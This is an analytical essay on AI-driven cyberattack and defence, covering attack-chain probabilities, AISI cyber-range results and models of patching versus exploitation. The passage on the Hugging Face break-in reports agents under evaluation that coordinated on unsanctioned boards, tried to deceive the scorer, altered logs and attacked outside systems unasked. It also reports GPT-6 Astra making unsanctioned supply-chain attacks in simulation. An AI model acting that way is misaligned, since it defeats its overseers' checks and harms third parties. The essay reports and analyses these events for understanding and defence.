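The first barrier may be a sandbox, which lets the viewing program draw a picture on the screen but not open other files or start other programs. To get out, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the sandbox or in the operating system beneath it. The two Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 built did not use a second flaw of this kind, which is one reason they worked only in a weakened test version.

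Once outside the sandbox, the attacker has the permissions of the employee who opened the scan. Careful organisations let only administrators install software or create accounts, and administrators use separate accounts for that work, sometimes on separate computers. Even if he gains administrator rights on one machine, the records system may accept connections from only a few others. Factories and power stations often separate their control equipment from the office network in the same way.

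The last barrier is the people who defend the system. An intruder leaves traces in logs, security software raises alerts, and staff can disconnect a machine or cancel a password. They can stop even an attacker who exploits previously unknown flaws, and the longer the attack takes, the more chances they have to notice it.

Any of these barriers may be weak or missing. CISA got very different results when its testers staged attacks on two organisations (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

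Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of escaping the sandbox, a 60% chance of then gaining administrator rights, a 40% chance of reaching the records system from there, and a 50% chance of finishing before being stopped. The attack succeeds only if all four steps do, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Case | Escape sandbox | Gain administrator rights | Reach records system | Finish in time | Overall |
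|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 6% |
| A second, equally good sandbox flaw | 75% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 9% |
| Nobody watching the logs | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 12% |
| A stolen administrator password | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| A more capable attacker | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |

A hundred more sandbox flaws would help the attacker less than one stolen password. They would make the first step almost certain to succeed, but the overall chance of success could not rise above 12%, because the other three steps would be as hard as before.

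Counting combinations of flaws can also mislead. Suppose a browser has ten flaws that let an attacker run code inside the sandbox and two that let the code escape it. These form 20 possible pairs, but fixing the two escape flaws eliminates all of them. An attacker needs only one pair, and fixing nine of the ten other flaws would take more work and still leave two.

The percentages are invented, and real attackers have advantages that the multiplication leaves out. An attacker who can try ten times, with an independent 6% chance each time, has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerts the staff. If the attacker doesn't care which hospital they control, they can attack a hundred and expect to get six. Attackers who get better at one step also tend to get better at others, as in the last row. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's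 Mythos* describes Mythos Preview as able to combine several small vulnerabilities into one serious attack, which would make minor flaws more dangerous than their individual ratings suggest.

### Getting in without a software flaw

An attacker doesn't always need a software flaw, as the stolen password in the table shows. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, 69% of the breaches with a known entry route began with something other than an exploited flaw, although exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common route for the first time. Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to organisations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

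Perfect patching would not have kept those attackers from getting in, since a stolen password or a deceptive message works just as well on a fully updated machine. It also would not have stopped all of the other 31%, because some used zero-days and some of the rest would presumably have switched to another route.

Deception may be getting easier as people do more of their work on phones. BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point* reports that, in the same Verizon study, attempts to deceive people on mobile devices succeeded 40% more often than email phishing. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the previous year's edition found a human element in about 60% of breaches, a share that had hardly changed.

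The share of breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose from 15% in Verizon's 2024 report to 30% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. These shares overlap with those for flaws and stolen passwords, since an attacker may use either to get into the supplier. An organisation that patches all its own machines still depends on how well its suppliers look after theirs. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. The Next Web reports that they had guessed the model's web address.

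Faulty configuration is harder to quantify, but AI models seem good at finding it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several frontier models examine a test copy of its own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Defenders can also run such searches, with the advantage of being allowed to look everywhere.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The models could find new vulnerabilities but usually didn't need to.

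### AI models in test networks

AISI measures how far AI models can carry an attack on their own in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

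In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports three successes in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with two in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and updated the GPT-5.5 result in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

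The table adds a harder range, Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
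| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection only |

The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could be chance, though the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. In a long attack, a small improvement at each step produces a much larger improvement in the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. The models also got further with more computing power, and were still making progress as they approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model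 reads and writes) per attempt.

The first two ranges were easier to attack because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy partly answers that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that its builders planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own. The range represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area.

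*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

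AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

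The most important limitation is that neither people nor AI responded to the attack. Zero Energy is good evidence that the best models can get past technical barriers, but it hardly tests the fourth step in the hospital example. A security team working around the clock might well notice an intruder within 15 hours, but a team that is away from six in the evening until nine the next morning could miss the whole attack.

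Two other tests included some measure of detection. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra sets of individual tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in evading detection, against 51% for the older model. Evading detection seems to be improving much more slowly than the other two skills, at least on these tasks.

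Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardened range every time it finished a run. The two evaluators evidently mean different things by "hardened".

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested several models on a defended company network and scored them on what its logs and intrusion sensors recorded. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The firm had deliberately given the models no supporting software. Adding some changed the ranking, as the article's title indicates, so a model that fails such a test alone may do much better with cheap supporting software.

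### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. The company runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-building tasks mentioned earlier, with each agent in its own sandbox. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

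On 8 July, one agent that had found no legitimate way to solve its task set up a message board on an internal OpenAI service that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. Many then tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

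noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents used the board that week and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. One agent found credentials for Hugging Face and later discovered how to make a server there return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the discovery to copy data and look for deeper access. The goal that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked.

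Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The investigation did not establish how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, because OpenAI had limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation.

For the same reason, the investigation does little to explain how people noticed the attack. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. So people failed to stop the agents for some time, even though the company had a record of the agents' reasoning.

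The agents also tried to interfere with those records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent made a command appear to do something else, though the investigators describe the cases they saw as tests that were easy to notice. Agents altered some logs, but the investigators found no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

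If agents share their discoveries, only one of them has to work out how to do each step of an attack. When a lone agent has a 1% chance of managing a step, 700 agents working independently have a 99.9% chance that at least one will. The true figure would be lower, because agents running the same model are likely to get stuck in the same places. Hundreds of intruders are also easier to notice than one.

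### When many systems share a component

The chances of getting past each barrier can be multiplied together only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of taking control of the records at each of ten hospitals, as in the first row of the earlier table. If the hospitals all use different software, the attacker has to start afresh at each one. If they use identical software in identical arrangements, the first three steps succeed at all ten or at none, and only the staff's reaction differs between hospitals.

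| | Different software | Identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals captured | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 46% | 12% |
| Chance of losing at least five | 0.015% | 7.5% |

The average loss is the same, but shared software makes successful attacks rarer and much larger. Losing five or more hospitals becomes about 500 times as likely.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Applications that use curl's library, for example, rely on different features of it, so a given flaw may matter in only some of them. Shared code also helps defenders, because one upstream fix can protect everyone who installs it.

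An attacker can also carry out a *supply-chain attack* by tampering with a shared component or the service that distributes it. In some of the summer's incidents, AI systems did this to real targets outside their tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models when given a cybersecurity test. An AI simulated everything outside the model, so nobody was harmed. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block this behaviour.

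Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is among the most widely shared components. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods.

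The US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices that were hard to reconcile. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be true if an attack is possible in principle but still too slow or expensive for most attackers, though neither the government nor the companies have given this explanation.

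These weaknesses lie in the mathematics of the algorithms, so a program can follow the standard perfectly and still have them. The earlier flaw in wolfSSL, which would have let an attacker forge websites' certificates, was a mistake in one library, and its maintainers corrected it. If the new weaknesses turn out to be practical to exploit, an attacker might read messages, impersonate trusted services or pass off malicious software as a genuine update, depending on which algorithms are affected. Separated networks and alert staff would still hinder him in many places, but he could attack a great many organisations at once.

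AI had already produced results of this kind on a smaller scale. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a newer digital-signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

Secrecy may not protect the December findings for long. Two companies reached such results separately within months, and they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third group would be more likely to find them too.

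The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms with *post-quantum* ones, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the findings don't affect NIST's standards for them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Equipment that no longer gets updates, like the printers in the first example, may never get the new algorithms.

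## Whether defenders can remove flaws faster than attackers use them

Defenders have to remove flaws faster than new ones arrive, or attackers will have more to choose from over time. They also have to close each dangerous flaw before somebody uses it, so reducing the total doesn't guarantee safety. An organisation that cuts its open flaws from 1,000 to 400 may still lose its records through one of the 400.

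### Flaws in and flaws out

Let *S* be the number of unfixed flaws on an organisation's machines, *A* the number that arrive each month, and *R* the number that defenders remove each month. *S* changes by *A* − *R* each month. A flaw counts towards *R* only after somebody has found it, a maintainer has released a fix and the organisation has installed it. In the long run, *R* can't exceed the rate of the slowest step.

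In a hypothetical example, an organisation's software starts with 1,000 flaws. Each month, searchers find 5% of the undiscovered flaws, programmers add 20 new ones, and maintainers can fix up to 60. Owners install every fix immediately. In the first month, searchers find 50 flaws, maintainers fix them all, and programmers add 20, leaving 970. As the total shrinks, searchers find fewer each month, and the total eventually settles at 400, where the 20 flaws found each month equal the 20 added.

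AI then raises the share found each month to 20%. It also helps programmers write so much more software that they introduce 80 flaws each month. Maintainers can still fix only 60, so the number of unfixed flaws grows by 20 a month, even though searchers initially find four times as many.

| | Without AI | With AI, 60 fixes a month | With AI, 100 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the first month | 50 | 200 | 200 |
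| Open after 1 month | 970 | 1,020 | 980 |
| Open after 12 months | 724 | 1,240 | 760 |
| Of these, found but not fixed | 0 | 799 | 319 |
| Open after 36 months | 495 | 1,720 | 400 |

Better searching changes the mix of open flaws. After a year with AI and 60 fixes a month, somebody has already reported almost two-thirds of them. Raising fixes to 100 a month makes the number of open flaws fall instead of grow, even if the search doesn't improve.

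Slow installation adds to all these totals. If owners took three months to install each fix, the organisation without AI, which releases 20 fixes a month, would eventually have 60 fixed flaws waiting for installation. With AI and the ability to make 100 fixes a month, it would release 80 a month and have 240 waiting. Slow installation therefore does more harm when discovery and repair are faster.

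The model treats all flaws as equal and leaves out attackers, who may reach a few of the flaws long before defenders do.

### When both sides speed up

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it for the first time. In the paper's simplest example, defenders have a fixed patching capacity, while the number of exploits rises in proportion to the number of open flaws.

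Without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. Attackers exploit each open flaw at a rate of 0.025 per unit of time. Yun and colleagues then multiply the rates by four to represent AI.

| Case | Flaws arriving | Patching capacity | Average stock, relative to a reference level | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42% | 2.06 |
| AI for attack and defence | 20 | 10 | 42% | 8.24 |
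| AI for attack only | 20 | 2.5 | 81% | 13.23 |

When both sides speed up fourfold, flaws arrive, get fixed and get exploited four times as fast. The average number of open flaws stays the same, and attackers still exploit 41% of the flaws that arrive, but the organisation suffers four times as many exploits a year. If each exploit does as much damage as before, the organisation is much worse off even though it has kept pace with attackers.

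A rough calculation confirms the pattern but not the exact numbers. In a steady state, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive. With five arriving and 2.5 patched, attackers must exploit the other 2.5, which happens when 100 flaws are open. The same calculation gives 10 exploits when both sides have AI and 17.5 when only attackers do. The published figures are lower, and 2.5 patches and 2.06 exploits account for only 4.56 of the five arrivals. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

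The attack-only case depends on the assumption that AI for attackers also quadruples the number of arriving flaws. If five flaws still arrived and attackers exploited each one four times as fast, the steady state would have 25 open flaws instead of 100, and there would still be 2.5 exploits. Attackers were already going to exploit every flaw the defenders missed, so greater speed would only make those exploits happen sooner. The large increase in the paper comes from the extra flaws. A fourfold rise in arrivals may be realistic if "arrival" means that somebody discovers a flaw, since AI speeds up discovery, but it is less realistic if "arrival" means that a programmer writes one.

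The assumption that a flaw leaves the queue after one exploit also matters, because in practice the flaw stays open to other attackers until the owner installs a fix. Yun and colleagues write that their insights also hold if flaws stay open after an attack. But with patching capacity at half the arrival rate, the number of open flaws would then grow without limit.

The example's 41% share of flaws exploited is also far too high. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and Gamblin classed less than 1% of new entries from two large issuers of CVE identifiers as needing prompt action. Yun and colleagues use the example to build intuition, not to forecast.

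In a version of the model where 100 flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders who can patch 10 suffer about 84 exploits, those who can patch exactly 100 suffer 6.79, and those who can patch 200 suffer 0.29. Spare capacity helps because flaws arrive irregularly, and a team that is always fully occupied can't catch up after a busy week.

Yun and colleagues tested the repair side of their model on 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing had found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. A minority of these flaws stayed open far longer than the rest. In a simulation based on these records, shifting effort towards busy periods without increasing the total cut the average number of open flaws by 45%, from 268 to 147. Maintainers can't shift their effort as freely in practice, because an engineer who knows one project may be of little use to another, and volunteers can't save unused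 time from quiet weeks for busy ones. The records contain no exploits, so they can't be used to test the attack side of the model.

### When attackers attract more attackers

When an attacker exploits a flaw, others often copy the method. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the paper by Yun and colleagues, models this effect. In the model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a certain rate, exploits the flaw once and leaves. Some attackers also arrive independently. Defenders have to discover the flaw before it joins a queue for patching.

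The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if *attacker growth* is lower than both the *discovery rate* and the *effective patching rate*. Attacker growth is the rate at which each attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. The discovery rate is how fast defenders find a given flaw. The effective patching rate is the patching capacity left after keeping up with new flaws.

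This condition follows from two exponential rates. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after time *t* is e^(−*dt*), where *d* is the discovery rate, while the expected number of attackers exploiting it grows roughly as e^(*gt*), where *g* is the attacker growth rate. If *g* is smaller than *d*, old flaws become rare faster than their attackers multiply. If *g* is larger, the few flaws that stay undiscovered for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average number per flaw has no limit, although most flaws could still have few exploits or none. The same reasoning applies to delays in patching.

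The first two rows of the table are the paper's own examples. The other two apply its formula to different assumptions.

| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker arrivals, discovery and patching capacity doubled | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| The same, with attackers also exploiting twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
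| Every rate doubled, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Attackers and defenders don't really improve equally in Cosandal and colleagues' second example, which they use to conclude that equal improvements can make a safe system unsafe. Attackers attract newcomers twice as fast (0.8 instead of 0.4) but still exploit the flaw and leave at the same rate (0.25). Their growth rate is the difference between these two rates, so it almost quadruples, from 0.15 to 0.55.

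AI should also speed up exploitation. In this model that helps defenders, because attackers who finish sooner have less time to attract others, and the expected number of exploits falls to 6.6. This isn't a reason for optimism, because the result depends on the assumption that each attacker exploits a flaw once and leaves, whereas an AI-directed campaign can use one flaw against hundreds of victims. If every rate doubles, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays at 34, but flaws arrive twice as often. Yun and colleagues likewise find that equal acceleration leaves the odds for each flaw unchanged but increases the damage per year.

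The number of attackers can't grow without limit either, because the world has finitely many attackers and vulnerable machines. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the expected number of exploits then stays finite even if nobody fixes it. "Unbounded" is therefore best read as a warning that a few long-neglected flaws may cause most of the harm.

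The paper's advice on dividing effort is less sensitive to these assumptions. If discovery and patching share a budget, the expected number of exploits is lowest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. With a total budget of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at a rate of 0.3, the best split is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching. Discovery and patching rarely cost the same in practice, so the exact split doesn't apply. But in Anthropic's open-source search, discovery is so far ahead of repair that the next dollar would probably do more good spent on fixes.

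### Why closing most flaws may not be enough

An attacker may need only one open flaw, as with the criminal group's 20 flaws in the mail server. If an attacker knows of ten flaws and defenders have an independent 90% chance of closing each in time, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Overlap between the two sides' searches can change this result completely.

| Situation | Chance the attacker keeps at least one of ten | Average number kept |
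|---|---|---|
| Each flaw closed with 90% probability, independently | 65% | 1 |
| Both sides use similar tools, so each is closed with 99% probability | 10% | 0.1 |
| Defenders close all ten with 90% probability, otherwise none | 10% | 1 |
| Eight closed with 99% probability, two that defenders can't find | 100% | 2.1 |

In the second row, defenders find nearly everything the attacker finds because they search in the same way. In the third, either all the flaws are removed or none are, perhaps because a single update fixes them all. The attacker then fails far more often than with independent flaws, but can use all ten if the owner doesn't install the update. In the last row, the attacker has a better model and can get in through two of the flaws, even when defenders remove nearly all of the other eight.

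Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, makes a similar point with a weaker attacker. In Lohn's example, a defender's AI finds and blocks a million ways in, while an attacker's inferior AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a much larger pool, the attacker will probably find some that the defender missed. But if the better AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker can't get in without an equally capable model. The AI searches of 2026 fall between these two cases, because their findings overlap too much to be random draws, but even repeated runs of the same model find some different flaws.

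All this assumes that an attacker needs only one flaw. Closing most flaws is more effective against an exploit chain, which requires several at once.

### How the balance changes with more effort

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

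They compare defenders' search for software flaws to defending a border with a wall. A wall along half the border does little, because invaders go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. Similarly, a small search leaves most flaws for attackers to find, while a very thorough one leaves almost none.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *x* of them while the defenders find *y*, both searching at random. The defenders miss a share (*N* − *y*)/*N* of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker has *x* × (*N* − *y*)/*N* flaws that the defenders don't know about. The table shows the result for 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column departs from the original model by assuming that defenders fix only 60% of the flaws they find.

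| Flaws found by each side | Usable by the attacker if defenders close all they find | If defenders close 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 94 |
| 500 | 250 | 350 |
| 900 | 90 | 414 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

In the original model, the attacker's advantage peaks when each side has found half the flaws, then falls to zero. If repair is incomplete, the number of usable flaws levels off at around 400, and defenders gain almost nothing from the later stage that should favour them. To benefit from that stage, they need to repair flaws thoroughly as well as search for them thoroughly.

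Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that all flaws are equally easy to find, that nobody adds new ones during the search, and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. They report that relaxing these assumptions within reason doesn't remove the basic pattern. If some flaws are harder to find, defenders take longer to find nearly all of them, and if new flaws are added, defenders have to keep searching to maintain that level. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that defence is favoured in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones.

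Defenders benefit from the start when they tend to find the same flaws as attackers. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who searched no harder than the defenders would never find one that they had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, which could offset the attackers' early gain. The duplicate reports that maintainers received in 2026 support this prediction, but they don't show that the overlap is large enough to offset that gain.

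It is hard to tell where today's software lies on the curve. Repeated AI searches of curl and Firefox hadn't clearly stopped turning up new flaws by November 2026, which suggests that defenders haven't yet reached the point of finding almost everything. Programs that get less attention are probably further from that point.

### What each side can do that the other can't

Most of these models give attackers and defenders the same abilities, but in practice their positions are very different. Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, then considered how AI might affect each. Lohn concluded that AI will strengthen some advantages on both sides and weaken others, with no single answer overall.

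Companies that keep their source code private can search it for flaws directly, while an outside attacker usually has only the finished program. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, because attackers can read their code too. Research on whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more is inconclusive, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe.

Defenders can also use as much computing power as they can afford on their own networks. Lohn gives the example of scanning a gigabyte of software for flaws, which a defender can do easily. An intruder inside the network would risk detection by scanning the software there or sending it elsewhere, and so may have to use a smaller AI model. Defenders don't have this advantage with software that an attacker can download and study on their own computers.

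Early access to a new model also helps defenders, but how much depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 500 flaws that nothing else can, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get a similar model after three months, 307 flaws are still open, and if they get it after a year, 71 are. If defenders fixed only 2% a month, 392 would still be open after a year, so early access would have helped them little.

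Finally, defenders can search a program for flaws before its release. If they fix a flaw then, they don't have to announce it, users don't have to install a patch, and attackers never get to exploit it. Flaws are easiest to remove at this stage, but searching before release doesn't remove flaws from software already in use.

Defenders have to keep their systems running while they change them, whereas attackers don't have to repair anything and may lose very little if an attack fails. Lohn cites the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which crashed computers at airlines and many other businesses. Owners test updates before installing them because they fear such accidents. AI could help by predicting which updates are safe, and Lohn thinks installing updates is one of the areas where defenders have the most to gain, because attackers are already fast.

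Most attackers can also choose their targets. A criminal who wants a ransom can pick whichever hospital or school has the weakest defences. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes this advantage much greater. Developing an exploit used to cost about the same however many victims it had, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Cheap AI agents could make it profitable to attack obscure programs too, even if the agents rarely succeed. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $5,000, an attacker profits with one success in 2,000 attempts.

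This argument depends on failed attempts continuing to have few consequences for the attacker. Lohn points out that defenders share what they learn, often automatically, and that more attacks give them more chances to trace the attackers. A criminal who tries the same method on 10,000 organisations with a 1% success rate can expect 100 victims, but only about five if defenders recognise the method after 500 attempts and block it everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their methods, which would make the methods harder to recognise, but neither paper has measurements that show how much agents can vary them.

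AI may also reduce the gap between strong and weak defenders. Large companies employ specialists around the clock, which small ones can't afford. Lohn suggests that if everyone had access to expert AI, small organisations might become harder targets than large ones because they have fewer systems to defend. Many small organisations are still far from that point, as the schools hit by August's AI-directed campaign show.

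Even before AI, researchers disagreed about whether cyberspace favours attackers. Many analysts and policymakers have held that it does, but Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputes this with a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, an operation against Iran's nuclear programme that exploited four zero-days in Windows. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five levels at which the balance can differ, from a single system to cyberspace as a whole. Firefox could therefore become very hard to attack while the internet as a whole becomes easier to attack because attackers turn to neglected devices.

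### Adding fewer flaws

In the stock model, if repair keeps up, the number of flaws eventually settles at a level proportional to the rate at which new ones arrive. Halving that rate would halve the level, even if searching did not improve. The rate depends on how much code programmers write, how many flaws each line contains, and what share of those flaws escape checks before release.

AI affects all three. Lohn warns that faster software development could create more targets and more code to defend. As a hypothetical example, if AI tripled the amount of new code but halved the number of flaws per line, the number of new flaws would rise by 50%. AI can therefore write safer code than people do and still add more flaws in total. In this example, catching a third of the flaws before release would bring the number back to its old level.

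Repairs are new code too, and about 4.5% of the AI-written patches in 1Password's test introduced a new vulnerability.

Programmers can avoid some kinds of mistake by using a *memory-safe language*, such as Rust. These languages normally prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for its data, while older languages such as C leave the programmer to check for this. If the image library in the example had been written in a memory-safe language, the malformed file would probably have made the program stop with an error instead of overwriting its own memory.

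By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts published with it attribute 17.3% of them (14) to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented. The other 67 would have been possible in Rust too, because memory safety does not stop a program from, for example, sending a password to the wrong server.

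Memory mistakes may make up a larger share of the flaws in other software. People have tested curl for years with tools that are especially good at finding these mistakes, so fewer may be left. The count also doesn't show how dangerous the 14 were. Memory mistakes were the most common kind among the Chromium flaws that attackers had used, so preventing 17% of flaws could prevent a larger share of successful attacks.

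It has become cheap to produce a first rewrite of an old program. In November, somebody used AI agents to convert curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, reportedly for $8,600. In the roughly three weeks this took, the curl project fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version included none of those fixes. Stenberg argues that a replacement also needs people who will maintain it for decades, and that producing the code once was never the hard part. A conversion can also copy mistakes in the original program's logic.

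A gentler approach is to write only new code in a memory-safe language and fix old flaws as people find them. If an old flaw's chance of being found stays constant over time, and flaws last four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, about 29% would remain after five years. The share is probably higher once undiscovered flaws are counted. But each year of safer new code would leave fewer memory flaws to find later.

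*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Testing may miss an input that triggers a flaw, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. A proof that the image library never writes outside its own memory would have ruled out the flaw of March 2019 before the library shipped. Lohn argues that if AI helps defenders prove more systems secure, even superhuman attackers will have fewer ways in.

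This would change the race, because a better model can't find a flaw that doesn't exist, although it can still find one that the proof doesn't cover. Proving that a program handles memory correctly doesn't establish that it checks passwords correctly, and the proof may also depend on other software and hardware working as expected. Programmers who change the code have to check the proof again. A proof about a program also doesn't protect against weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December.

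## Whether abundant weaknesses make a sudden AI takeover possible

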